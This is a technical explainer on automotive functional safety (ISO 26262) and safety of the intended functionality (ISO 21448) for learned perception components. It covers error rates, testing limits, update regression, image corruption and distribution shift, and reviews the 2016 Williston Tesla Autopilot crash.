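# Why learned components do not behave like conventional software, and how safety of the intended functionality responds

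## Conventional components and functional safety before machine learning

Functional safety deals with hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Carmakers practise it under ISO 26262, an international standard from 2011. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. Engineers call the absence of unreasonable risk from these hazards safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF. ISO 21448 matters most for vehicles that use cameras and other sensors to detect what is around them. Learned components, which are software whose behaviour comes from example data, now do much of this work. Conventional components are software that programmers write to a specification.

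The International Organization for Standardization, ISO (2022), gives the example of a car on a highway whose automated emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. Suppose the car brakes hard and a workshop then checks it. The camera delivers a sharp picture, the computer passes its self-tests, the software matches the released version byte for byte, and the brakes respond correctly to a braking request. Every part passes, but the car may well brake for the same sign again. Emergency braking has been compulsory on newly registered cars in the European Union since July 2024, so the problem applies to ordinary cars as much as driverless ones.

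### What engineers expect of a conventional component

One part of an emergency braking system decides when to brake. An engineer might write this much simplified requirement for it: if the vehicle ahead is less than one second away at the current closing speed, and the driver is not braking, request full braking. A programmer turns the requirement into a few lines of code that divide the gap by the closing speed and compare the result with 1.0. At a closing speed of 25 metres per second (90 km/h), a gap of 20 metres gives 0.8 seconds and the car brakes, while a gap of 60 metres gives 2.4 seconds and it does not.

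Each line of this code traces back to a phrase in the specification, and each phrase has a corresponding test. Another engineer can read the logic and check it without consulting the programmer. Engineers picture the process as a V. Requirements run down the left side, from the vehicle to the system to the individual software unit. Tests run up the right side, comparing each finished piece with the requirement at the same level. Engineers know in advance that any departure from the specification counts as wrong behaviour.

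Three terms describe how such a departure comes about. A *fault* is an abnormal condition that can cause an element of the system to fail. An *error* is a discrepancy between a computed, observed or measured value and the true, specified or theoretically correct one. A *failure* is the end of an intended behaviour because a fault has taken effect. Suppose the programmer forgets that the radar delivers the closing speed in kilometres per hour. The missing conversion is the fault. At a gap of 60 metres, the program divides 60 by 90 and gets 0.67 instead of 2.4, which is the error. The failure is that the car brakes hard when it has plenty of room.

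The missing conversion is a *systematic* fault. Every car with this software has it, and it appears whenever the same conditions recur. *Random hardware* faults come from physical parts, such as when a transistor wears out or a stray particle flips a bit in memory. They may also be intermittent. FAME's *Fault* (2025), an entry in a European taxonomy of automated driving, gives the example of a switch about to break down. Engineers cannot predict when a given chip will break, but they can estimate how often chips of that type break, and a second chip can take over from the first. A second copy of a flawed program gives no such protection, because both copies go wrong together. *Abbreviations and Definitions*, a glossary from the chip maker Microchip, states that redundancy in general does not protect against systematic failures and that only a change of design, process or function removes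 them.

### How ISO 26262 works

ISO 26262 adapts an older standard, IEC 61508, which covers the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems across industries. The 2011 edition applied to passenger cars of up to 3.5 tonnes, and the 2018 edition added trucks, buses and motorcycles. According to Part 1 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the risks it covers are systematic failures and random hardware failures.

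Engineers first define the *item* (the system under study) and what it does for the vehicle. In the hazard analysis and risk assessment that follows, they identify the harmful behaviour the vehicle would show if the item malfunctioned. They combine each hazard with a driving situation to form a hazardous event, then rate every event on three scales.

| Class | Severity of injury | Exposure to the situation | Controllability |
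|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Incredibly unlikely | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light to moderate | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe or life-threatening, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable, by most drivers |
| 3 | Life-threatening with survival uncertain, or fatal | Medium probability | Difficult or impossible to control |
| 4 | (no such class) | High probability | (no such class) |

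The three classes together give an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, from A (least stringent) to D (most stringent). The standard uses a lookup table, which is equivalent to adding the three class numbers when none is zero. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower gives QM (quality management), which is not an ASIL and means that a manufacturer's ordinary quality processes suffice. Loss of braking on all wheels is a standard example of ASIL D, and loss of tail lights is a standard example of ASIL A.

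An analyst might rate unintended emergency braking on a motorway, at speed and with another vehicle close behind, as follows. A rear-end collision could kill, so severity is S3. Cars spend much of their time in such traffic, so exposure is E4. Most drivers behind would manage to brake or swerve, so controllability is C2. The ratings sum to 9, which gives ASIL C. An analyst who thought the braking too sudden for most following drivers would choose C3 and get ASIL D, while one who expected survivable injuries would choose S2 and get ASIL B. Reasonable people can differ by a letter or two, and safety researchers have criticised the method for this unreliability.

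Exposure in this scheme concerns the driving situation, not how often the braking system malfunctions, because the analysis assumes the malfunction and rates how bad it would be. The ASIL rating can also vary within a single function. In a dissertation on electromechanical brakes, Schrade found that such a system must guarantee low decelerations with ASIL D, while high decelerations generally fall under lower levels. The likely reason is exposure, since drivers need gentle braking on every trip but seldom need hard braking.

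From each hazardous event the engineers derive a *safety goal*, for instance that the vehicle must not brake harder than a stated limit for longer than a stated time without a valid request. The goal inherits the event's ASIL, and the requirements that engineers derive from the goal for sensors, control units and software usually inherit it too. Becker, Arthur and Brewer (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System*, carried out this concept phase for an ordinary brake with antilock, traction and stability control. They analysed the system's functions and control actions with three hazard analysis methods and derived eight safety goals and 198 functional safety requirements, which cover parts as specific as the wheel speed sensors, the power supply and the communication lines. One of their hazards is "potential unintended vehicle deceleration",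 which is what happens to the car with the road sign.

The ASIL then determines how much care the rest of the development needs. The standard sets numerical targets for random hardware failures. Software faults are all systematic, so software has no comparable failure rate, and the standard prescribes methods for it instead. A fairly informal walkthrough of the design may be enough at ASIL A, while higher levels call for formal inspections. For ASIL C and D, the standard highly recommends semi-formal modelling languages, which describe a design in diagrams with fixed meanings. For ASIL D, it also highly recommends tests which show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the braking rule above, one test would change only the time to collision and another only the driver's braking. Engineers may also split a requirement between two sufficiently independent parts,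 such as a pair of headlights, and develop each to a lower level.

All of these methods are used to find or prevent departures from a specification, or to contain their effects. They would very probably catch the missing conversion from kilometres per hour.

### The assumption behind functional safety

ISO 21448 states in its introduction that the ISO 26262 series "assumes that the intended functionality is safe" and addresses faults that cause hazards by making a system deviate from that functionality. ISO's marked-up comparison of the 2011 and 2018 editions of ISO 26262 shows that the first edition already excluded "nominal performance", meaning how well a system does its job when it works properly. It did so even for functions with their own performance standards, such as brakes and adaptive cruise control. Part 3 of *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), which covers the concept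 phase, keeps the exclusion.

This division of labour was sensible for most of what was in a car in 2011. It is easy to specify what a brake should do, and a brake that does it is itself safe. Similarly, ISO does not intend ISO 21448 for airbags or stability control, because it considers the existing ways of designing and testing them well established and trusted.

The road sign case falls outside this division. The brake system that Becker and colleagues analysed takes requests from the driver and from other vehicle systems. Functional safety covers faults that corrupt a request or make the brake act without one. In the road sign case, the request was genuine. The braking rule computed the gap and the closing speed correctly and compared them with the right limit, but the object was a sign and not a vehicle.

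There is a fair case that this is a fault. Nobody intended the car to brake for signs, and ISO 26262 counts behaviour that departs from the design intent as malfunctioning behaviour. The output "car" also fits the standard's definition of an error, since it differs from the true value. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aviation, rail and car industries, follows the dependability literature in defining a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of a change of state that may lead to failure. Under that definition, an investigator could simply judge the training of the software to be a systematic fault.

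ISO grants that such shortcomings could be read as systematic faults, but notes that the measures against them differ from those in ISO 26262 and complement them. ISO 21448 also supports this distinction by defining intended behaviour as what the developer regards as nominal, allowing for the inherent limits of the technology. A camera system that misreads an occasional sign may therefore still be behaving as intended. Treating these shortcomings separately from faults seems better in practice. If an investigator calls the misread sign a fault, the next step under ISO 26262 is to find and correct the abnormal condition, but a learned component may not have one.

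### How engineers train and use a learned detector

The *perception function* of a vehicle turns sensor data into a list of objects with their classes and positions. In a camera system, its core is usually a detector, a neural network that takes an image and outputs boxes around the objects in it.

Engineers train the detector before the vehicle goes on sale. They collect a large number of road images, and people label them by drawing a box around each car, pedestrian, sign and so on and naming its class. The network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called weights, often many millions of them. Write *x*ᵢ for an image, *u*ᵢ for its labels and *h* for the function that the network computes with weights θ. A training program then looks for the weights that make the average loss

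(1/*n*) Σ *L*(*h*(*x*ᵢ; θ), *u*ᵢ)

over the *n* training images as small as possible, where the loss *L* measures how far the network's boxes and classes are from the labels. The program takes a few images at a time, works out in which direction each weight would have to move to lower the loss, shifts all the weights slightly that way, and repeats. When the engineers are satisfied they freeze the weights and install the network. At no point does anyone write down what a car looks like.

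This procedure can run flawlessly and still produce a function that differs from the ideal one. Delseny and colleagues list three reasons. Machine learning theorists also call these errors, in a sense unrelated to the one above. The family of functions that the engineers chose may not contain the ideal one (*approximation error*). The training images are only a sample of the scenes the camera will record (*estimation error*, or generalization error). And the search may stop at weights that are better than all their neighbours but not the best overall (*optimization error*). These errors are in addition to any mistakes the programmers make.

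As the car moves, the network processes successive images and produces many candidate boxes for each, each box with a class and a *confidence score* between 0 and 1. Training alone does not make this score a probability, although it looks like one. A short conventional routine merges duplicates, discards candidates that score below a fixed *threshold*, and passes on the rest as the list of objects. The braking rule receives only this list, not the image.

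The choice of threshold is less innocent than it looks. Suppose one image yields these five candidates (the numbers are invented):

| What is really there | Class in the detector's output | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Van ahead | Car or van | 0.94 |
| Road sign | Car or van | 0.71 |
| Parked car, half hidden | Car or van | 0.66 |
| Shadow on the road | Pedestrian | 0.45 |
| Pedestrian in a dark coat | Pedestrian | 0.38 |

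At a threshold of 0.5, the list contains the van, the parked car and a sign misclassified as a vehicle, but not the pedestrian. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 adds the pedestrian but also the shadow. Raising it to 0.75 removes the sign but also the parked car. No threshold gets all five right, because the sign scores higher than the parked car and the shadow scores higher than the pedestrian. Engineers can choose which mistakes to accept, but to avoid them they need a better network or a second source of information.

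The example contains all three kinds of recognition error. A *missed detection*, or false negative, is a real object that the perception function does not report, like the pedestrian at 0.5. A *false detection*, or false positive, is a reported object that does not exist, like the shadow at 0.35. A *misidentification* is a real object reported as something else, like the sign. With an emergency brake, a missed detection can mean the vehicle doesn't brake when it needs to, and a false detection can mean it brakes for nothing. The effect of a misidentification depends on which two classes are confused. Reporting a lorry as a car may change little, but reporting a sign as a car can stop the vehicle on a motorway. Test software often counts a misidentification twice, in this case as a missed sign and a false car, so the number of misidentifications may not be clear from the overall error counts.

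How often each kind occurs depends on where the vehicle drives. Engineers therefore specify an *operational design domain*, or ODD, which ISO defines as the "specific conditions under which a given driving automation system is designed to function". ISO notes that "designed" here means "specified". The conditions can cover place, time and environment, such as motorways only, by day, without snow. They can also cover the system itself, including its speed and sensor capability. The domain is limited for driving automation at levels 1 to 4 and unlimited only at level 5, full automation.

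People collecting training images can use an operational design domain (ODD) to decide which roads and weather to cover. An ODD also gives a reason to switch the system off when it starts to snow. But it describes conditions in broad categories. "Motorways by day", for example, includes every sign on every motorway, even one that the detector mistakes for a car.

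## How learned components differ from conventional software

No document completely specifies what a learned detector should report for a given image. The operational design domain specifies only where the detector has to work. Most of the differences from conventional software follow from this lack of a complete specification.

### Examples in place of a specification

The braking rule started as a single sentence that covers every gap and closing speed, including combinations nobody has tested. Writing such a sentence for pedestrians is much harder. "A person on foot" doesn't make clear whether a child on a parent's shoulders or a man pushing a bicycle counts. Even a perfect definition would be of little use to a programmer who has to apply it to a grid of brightness values. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, suggest that nobody may be able to specify this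 kind of function completely, because people seem to recognise categories like "pedestrian" partly by rules and partly from examples.

Engineers supply training examples in place of written requirements. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) states that these examples are the learned component's specification. They are a poor substitute, because a written requirement applies to an unlimited number of inputs, while a training set gives the right answer only for its own members. For all other inputs, engineers assume that an image lying "between" two examples should get an answer between theirs. Dangerous situations are also rare, so a training set can match everyday traffic well and still contain very few of them.

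A successful training run does not verify the network either. The training program searches for weights that fit the examples, so a good fit is expected whether or not the network does well on other images. The network can also fit the examples for the wrong reason. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that used snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Labelling mistakes also do damage. If someone forgets to draw a box around a cyclist, the training program treats that cyclist as background.

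Engineers can still partly specify a learned component. Salay and colleagues note that engineers can trace a broad requirement such as "identify pedestrians" to the hazards behind it, and can write detailed requirements for the training data and check the data against them. They can also state properties that partly specify the object to be detected. If pedestrians are always less than nine feet tall, the software can discard any taller "pedestrian" as a false detection. A similar rule, that vehicles stand on the road, might catch an overhead sign mistaken for a car, though probably not a low roadside sign.

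Conventional specifications can also be incomplete. *Understanding and Modeling AI-Intensive System Development* (Lavazza and Morasca, 2021) traces the Ariane 5 rocket disaster to an inadequate description of the horizontal speeds the rocket could reach. A good expert could have written down the right range, but engineers turned to machine learning to detect pedestrians because no expert can specify a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

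### Correctness as a rate

Lavazza and Morasca express the difference with a formula that the software theorist Jackson introduced for conventional systems:

*E*, *S* ⊢ *R*

If the environment behaves as described in *E*, and the machine meets its specification *S*, then the users' requirement *R* holds. When a conventional program fails on some input, somebody has made a mistake in the description, the specification or the code. Developers of a learned component start with only a sample of data from the environment instead of a full description. They expect *R* to hold for most inputs but hardly ever for all of them, and they choose the model that fails on as few inputs as possible.

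"Correct" then has to mean that some measure of performance exceeds a stated level. The simplest measure is the error rate,

err(*h*) = Pr[*h*(*x*) ≠ *u*],

the probability that the network's answer *h*(*x*) differs from the true answer *u* when an image *x* comes from the situations in which the vehicle drives. Nobody can compute this exactly, so engineers estimate it from images that they kept out of training. If a network gets 500 of 10,000 such images wrong, the estimate is 5.0%. Its standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 10,000), or about 0.22 percentage points, which puts the true rate roughly between 4.6% and 5.4%. That range allows only for the luck of the draw. It is no help if the test images come from the wrong roads.

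Conventional testing does not use accuracy rates. Felderer and Ramler (2021) point out in *Quality Assurance for AI-based Systems* that a component with 99% accuracy fails about once in a hundred runs, whereas testers of ordinary software treat every deviation from the expected output as a defect to fix.

### The same image gives the same output

Felderer and Ramler also call the behaviour of learned components "non-deterministic", a common description that is misleading for a detector with frozen weights. The network is a fixed sequence of arithmetic, so the same pixel values normally produce the same boxes and scores. There are small exceptions, since parallel hardware may add numbers in a different order and change the last digits, and a few techniques for estimating uncertainty deliberately switch off random parts of the network. Chance enters mostly during training, because the starting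 weights are usually random. Salay and colleagues note that training the same network twice on the same data may produce different results. After engineers have frozen the weights, it is still uncertain whether the output is right.

A detector looks random in use because a camera almost never records the same pixels twice. An error rate of one in a hundred describes a population of images. On any single image, the detector is either always right or always wrong, so repeating the test on that image adds no information.

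A detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame is quite likely to miss the same pedestrian in the next, because successive frames are nearly the same picture. Multiplying the per-frame probabilities therefore understates the risk of a run of misses. For a detector that misses a pedestrian in 1% of frames, multiplication would give a probability of 1 in 10²⁰ for ten misses in a row. A second copy of the network would miss the pedestrian too, so Salay and colleagues recommend redundant pedestrian recognisers with different models and training sets, so that a disagreement can serve as a warning. This helps only to the extent that the recognisers make different mistakes.

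### Code review and coverage

Branch coverage measures how thoroughly tests exercise conventional code. It is the percentage of a program's branches that the tests have executed. The braking rule has two branches, one that requests braking and one that does not, so if no test triggers braking, coverage will be below 100%.

The code of a typical neural network has hardly any branches. It multiplies inputs by weights, adds the products, sets negative sums to zero and repeats this in each layer, whatever the picture shows. One photograph of an empty road can therefore run nearly every line, and coverage may be close to 100% for a detector that nobody has tested on a pedestrian. The network distinguishes a car from a sign through the values of its weights, which branch coverage does not measure.

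Researchers have proposed substitutes for code coverage such as neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that the tests activate above a set threshold. Felderer and Ramler list it among the first techniques of its kind and still regard the choice of representative test inputs as an open problem. For *Automotive safety and machine learning*, Henriksson, Borg and Englund (2018) interviewed two experts on automotive functional safety and concluded that full branch coverage is irrelevant for a network. They would rather know how sensitive the network is to changes in its input, since a slight change should not cause a large change in the output.

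Learned components are similarly difficult to review. A reviewer can read the weights, such as 0.0173 and −0.2241, but neither number corresponds to a phrase in a requirement. Salay and Czarnecki (2018) observe in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* that a human who could follow a pedestrian classifier's logic would spot bad logic even without a specification, since everyone is an expert on recognising pedestrians.

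Some tools highlight the parts of an image that influenced a network's output. In *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020) cite a case in which such a tool showed that a network trained to steer had learned to use lanes, road edges and parked vehicles. This result is reassuring only for the images examined. They also note that nobody has shown these explanations to be complete, and that designers mostly use them to improve networks, not to support a safety assessment. According to the National Academies, methods of mathematical proof so far cover only narrow classes of image change and do not scale to large networks, so engineers have to rely on testing.

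### How much of ISO 26262 still applies

Salay and colleagues assessed which techniques in Part 6 of ISO 26262, the software part, engineers could use on a learned component. Of the 75 techniques they counted, 34 apply to individual software units and 41 to the architecture that connects them. They assumed that engineers would use machine learning only inside units and would program the architecture conventionally. They sorted the 34 unit-level techniques into three groups.

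| Group | Usual reason | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Applies directly | The technique treats the unit as a black box | Testing at boundary values |
| Applies after adaptation | The purpose carries over, but the method needs a readable design | Walk-through |
| Does not apply | The technique concerns program text | No multiple use of variable names |

Besides using black-box techniques, engineers can still inject faults, for instance by cutting connections in the network or changing weights at random. But about 40% of the unit-level techniques, roughly 14 of the 34, did not apply at all. The share hardly changed when Salay and colleagues counted only the recommended or highly recommended techniques. Most of the highly recommended techniques that applied directly were for the lower integrity levels, where less is at stake.

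In the same analysis, Henriksson and colleagues report that the standard highly recommends 27 of the 34 techniques for ASIL D, and that seven of these need adaptation: semi-formal notations, semi-formal verification, inspection, static code analysis, back-to-back comparison tests, branch coverage and the stricter coverage measure that tests each condition separately. Engineers depend heavily on these seven to check high-risk software. The two experts thought existing tools already covered static analysis and both kinds of coverage. The tools will probably run, but that does not make their results informative.

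A year later, Salay and Czarnecki examined which of the standard's verification methods (such as inspection) and testing methods remain usable if engineers lack either a specification or an implementation they can interpret. They gave each method a weight of 2 where the standard highly recommends it and 1 where it recommends it, divided the weight of the usable methods by the total, and averaged the results over the four ASILs.

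| Situation | Verification methods left | Testing methods left |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, interpretable implementation | 50% | 52% |
| Specification, implementation not interpretable | 26% | 97% |

A neural network that detects pedestrians usually has both problems, so at most 26% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods should remain.

These percentages are easy to over-read because they measure how well a list of techniques fits a technology, and they depend on the judgement of a few researchers. Losing a rule about variable names, for example, may reduce safety very little. All 34 techniques still apply to the conventional code around the network, such as the routine that merges duplicate boxes. ISO replaced the edition that Salay and colleagues analysed, *Road vehicles* (2011), with a second edition in December 2018.

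Salay and colleagues proposed that the standard describe techniques by their intent, for example by requiring accepted ways of making a design clearer instead of particular coding rules. They found nothing new in how a learned component fails, because it produces a wrong output for some input, as most failing software does. They did not conclude that carmakers should avoid machine learning, but they recommended against "end-to-end" designs, in which one network turns camera images directly into steering commands. Such a design has no stable units to assess, since retraining on slightly different data can rearrange the network's internal structure. For high integrity levels, they doubted that more or better data alone would ever reduce the error rate enough, and wanted the standard to require fault tolerance as well.

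### Changing anything changes everything

Programmers try to build software so that they can repair one part without changing the rest. If someone adds the missing conversion from kilometres per hour to the braking software, the calculated closing speed changes, but the code that reads the brake pedal does not.

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, described how machine learning undermines this practice. It called the problem entanglement and summed it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". It applied this principle to input signals, training settings, data selection and practically every other adjustment.

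This happens in a detector because the same weights contribute to many different decisions. Suppose engineers add 5,000 pictures of snowy roads to the training set. The training program adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss, but those weights also help to recognise pedestrians in dry weather. If the network gets much better on snow and slightly worse on pedestrians, the average loss still falls, and the training program has worked correctly.

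Updating a network can also affect other parts of the system. If a new detector gives generally higher scores than the old one, a threshold of 0.5 that suited the old detector lets more false detections through. Sculley and colleagues warn that a manually set threshold may no longer be valid after an update. They also describe learned components that have adapted to another component's errors, so that correcting those errors makes the whole system worse. Similarly, when several models vote, improving one can make the group less accurate if its remaining mistakes coincide more often with those of the others.

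This evidence comes from experience rather than controlled experiments, and the examples are mostly online services such as advertising and spam filtering. A car's detector changes less often, but the mechanism is the same whenever the manufacturer trains a new version.

### An update that improves accuracy and fails its tests

Entanglement complicates regression testing, the practice of rerunning old tests after a change, which normally requires every test that passed before to pass again. For example, a detector might classify 9,500 of 10,000 test images correctly, an accuracy of 95.0%. After engineers retrain it, the new version might correct 250 of the 500 errors but misclassify 150 images that the old version got right.

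| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,350 | 150 | 9,500 |
| Old version wrong | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| Total | 9,600 | 400 | 10,000 |

Accuracy rises to 96.0%, but a conventional regression test would reject the update because 150 tests that passed now fail. Rejecting it would be sensible for conventional software, where a new failure usually means that the programmer has broken something and can find and repair it without giving up the improvement. A learned component may have no faulty line of code to fix. The engineers could retrain with more images like the 150, but that would change all the weights again and probably cause failures on other images. If they insisted on no new failures, they might never release an update.

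A team can instead start by using McNemar's test to check whether the improvement is real. The test uses only the 400 images on which the two versions differ. If the versions were equally good, each of these images would be like a coin toss, and about 200 would favour the new version, with a standard deviation of 10. In fact, 250 favour it, which is five standard deviations higher, so luck is a very unlikely explanation.

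The team then has to look at which images got worse, because overall accuracy counts every error equally. Suppose 400 of the 10,000 images show pedestrians at night, and the old version got 360 of them right. If the new version corrects 10 of the old errors and introduces 60 new ones, it gets 310 right. Accuracy on pedestrians at night falls from 90.0% to 77.5%, even though overall accuracy rises to 96.0%. Most people would not want this update in a car, though they might well accept it if the 150 new errors across all the images were mostly lorries reported as cars.

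For this reason Sculley and colleagues recommend measuring performance slice by slice, and the National Academies want engineers to verify it separately in each driving scenario. A team can set a minimum for every slice, stricter where mistakes are more dangerous, and reject any version that falls below one. It can also keep the conventional rule for a small set of images that the detector must always get right. If a slice fails, the engineers can collect more training images of that kind or make errors on such images count for more in the loss. They should not train on the failed test images, since the test would then no longer measure performance on images the detector has not seen. They also need to choose the score threshold again before release.

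### Small changes to an image

Small changes in the input rarely change the braking rule's decision. At a closing speed of 25 metres per second, reducing the gap from 60 metres to 59.9 changes the time to collision from 2.400 seconds to 2.396, and the car still does not brake. Engineers know that the decision changes only near one second, and they test there. A network also has boundaries between its answers, but nobody knows where they all are, and some are very close to ordinary images.

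Deliberate changes to an image can affect a network's output much more than random noise of the same size, partly because their effects add up. Suppose a network computed one weighted sum of a million pixel values, with weights of 0.001 or −0.001. Someone who knew the weights could shift every pixel by 0.004, on a scale from 0 to 1, choosing each direction to increase the sum. The sum would change by 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.004 = 4, which could easily be enough to change the answer, though a person would see no difference in the image. If the directions were random, most of the effects would cancel and the sum would typically change by only about 0.004. Real networks are more complicated, but this example gives a fair idea of why the difference can be so large.

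Engineers call images with such deliberate changes adversarial examples. Progress against them has been slow. The National Academies wrote in 2025 that accuracy under attack had not risen much above 70% on RobustBench, a standard benchmark. Mohseni and colleagues treat deliberate manipulation as a matter of security rather than safety. This seems reasonable, but images can also change without an attacker, through blur, fog or dirt on the lens.

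Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) turned these ordinary changes into a benchmark. They tested image classifiers on a standard set of photographs altered by fifteen kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at several strengths. Networks that did well on the clean pictures did much worse on the corrupted ones. The benchmark became a model for later work on detectors. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) describes corrupted versions of the driving datasets KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo, with 27 kinds of degradation.

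Newer detectors still have the problem. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) reports a test of YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLOv11 and RT-DETR on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The test measured mean average precision (mAP), which is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and makes fewer false detections across the whole range of thresholds. All four detectors lost accuracy steadily as the corruption became more severe, and their curves had a similar shape.

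*REOBench* (2025) indicates the size of the loss, though for aerial images rather than road scenes. One network, SatMAE, scored 62.3 mAP on clean images and averaged 56.8 across twelve kinds of image change. Motion blur reduced its score to 56.9, rotation to 56.6 and a change of scale to 51.6. The decline is moderate, but an average score does not show which objects the network missed.

*Robust Onion* (2026) examines detectors that can search for any object a user names in words. They were robust when images contained one or two objects, and more robust on large objects than on small ones. Their robustness scores were nearly twice as high on one group of datasets, where about half the images show a single object, as on COCO, where about 12% do. Testing on easy images can therefore make a detector look more robust than it is. A distant pedestrian on a busy street is small and surrounded by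 other objects, so results from simple scenes are probably too optimistic for driving.

### When the world shifts

A detector's error rate depends on the images it receives, so it can rise even if nobody changes the detector's weights. Engineers call a difference between these images and the training images *distribution shift*. The braking rule does not get worse with age, because the relation between gap, closing speed and time stays the same.

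Suppose a detector gets 2% of images wrong by day and 20% at night, and 5% of the test images show night scenes. The measured error rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20% = 2.9%. If the car's owner does 30% of their driving at night, the rate becomes 0.70 × 2% + 0.30 × 20% = 7.4%. The rate rises because night scenes are more common on the road than in the test set, even though the network is unchanged and no new kind of scene has appeared.

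The National Academies list three causes of distribution shift, one of which is using a system in a different setting from the one that supplied its training data. This is familiar in medicine, where developers train a system on images from a university hospital and then use it in a hospital with a different mix of patients. The shift can also occur because the training data left out part of the operational design domain, or because engineers trained a detector on simulated images, as they often must for dangerous situations that are hard to record.

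New things also appear that no training set contained, such as a new type of vehicle. Engineers then have to notice the new type, collect and label images of it, and retrain and retest the detector, with all the side effects of retraining. Sculley and colleagues argue that tests before release are not enough in a changing world and recommend live monitoring. One of their checks compares how often a model predicts each class with how often that class actually occurs. Online services often receive the true answer soon after a prediction, for instance when a user clicks on an advertisement, but cars usually do not, so people first have to label a sample of the cars' recordings.

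A car could in principle slow down when it detects unfamiliar images, but its network may fail to detect some of them. A network learns mainly the features it needs for its training task, so it may classify a new kind of object as a familiar one if the two differ only in other features. Checking whether the car is still inside its operational design domain is nearly as hard. A satellite position can confirm that the car is on a motorway, but detecting fog may require the camera and another learned component, which also makes errors.

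## Two fatal crashes in systems that worked as designed, 2016 and 2018

Two fatal crashes in the United States show how a car can fail to recognise what is in front of it even when nothing is broken. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, examined both. The crashes involved the kind of hazard the SOTIF standard covers, though they did not prompt the standard, which engineers had already begun to draft.

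### Williston: a lorry across the road

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling east on US Highway 27A near Williston, Florida, in clear weather. The driver was using Autopilot, which steers the car within its lane and holds either a chosen speed or a distance to the vehicle ahead. Autopilot was a level 2 system, so the driver still had to watch the road. A lorry coming the other way turned left across the Tesla's lanes. The car hit the side of the trailer at 74 mph (119 km/h) and passed underneath, which tore off the car's roof and killed its driver.

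According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the two drivers could have seen each other from 1,132 feet (345 metres) away. At the Tesla's speed of 33 metres per second, that gave them up to 10.4 seconds to react. The Tesla did not brake or warn its driver, although its collision warning and automatic emergency braking were switched on. The recorded data contain no sign that the car detected the lorry, either as a moving hazard or as a stationary object.

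Both functions relied on a camera and radar. Tesla had designed them to prevent rear-end collisions by recognising slow, stopped and decelerating vehicles ahead in the same lane. A trailer crossing the road shows its side instead of its rear and moves across the lane.

The cruise control could also trigger emergency braking for an object in the car's path that the camera detected but could not classify as a vehicle, provided the radar detected it too. Requiring both sensors presumably reduces braking for false detections, but a miss by either sensor then prevents braking. The images investigators recovered from the car came from an earlier, unrelated event, so they do not show whether the camera, the radar or both missed the trailer.

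### Why the regulator found no defect

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets vehicle safety standards in the United States and investigates defects, opened an inquiry into the Tesla systems in June 2016 and closed it in January 2017. NHTSA concluded, as quoted by NTSB, that it had found no defects in design or performance, "nor any incidents in which the systems did not perform as designed".

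NHTSA had checked the Tesla's performance against its design and against other cars. It surveyed a dozen manufacturers and several suppliers, and none had designed emergency braking for crossing traffic in cars up to model year 2016. On a test track, the Tesla avoided most rear-end collisions. Neither the Tesla nor a Mercedes C300 responded effectively to vehicles that crossed its path, whether going straight or turning left. An earlier NHTSA project had identified eight types of collision between vehicles but could not validate tests for these two crossing types.

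This seems a fair answer to whether the braking system had a defect, but it leaves open whether a car with such a limitation should steer itself at 119 km/h on a road with crossing traffic.

### Driver attention and the wrong kind of road

Tesla's manual said that automatic steering was only for highways and limited-access roads. Vehicles enter and leave a limited-access road by ramps, so no traffic crosses it. US-27A has junctions and private driveways, but the software classed it as a "preferred" road and would have allowed Autopilot to drive at up to 90 mph. Board member Christopher Hart added that the manual's wording was ambiguous, since US-27A is arguably a highway, and that few owners read the manual.

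Tesla's manual described the operational design domain, but the software did not enforce it. The car could have done so, because it already used satellite positioning, map data and camera recognition of speed signs to work out what type of road it was on. NTSB concluded that drivers may misuse driver-assistance systems unless the systems restrict themselves to the conditions for which they were designed, and it recommended that manufacturers build in this restriction.

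Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip and detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. The longest period between warnings with no hands detected was nearly six minutes. The software used torque on the steering wheel to monitor the driver's attention, which is a poor measure because a driver can hold the wheel without looking at the road.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the lorry driver's failure to yield, combined with the Tesla driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It named Autopilot's design as a contributing factor because the system let the Tesla driver disengage from driving for long periods and use it in ways that went against Tesla's guidance. Investigators could not establish what he was doing instead of watching the road.

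After the crash, Tesla changed the timing of the warnings and set automatic steering to turn off after repeated warnings. Drivers could still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes a March 2019 crash in Delray Beach, Florida, in which a Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot engaged hit a lorry crossing a highway, and the Tesla's driver died.

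### Tempe: a pedestrian with changing labels

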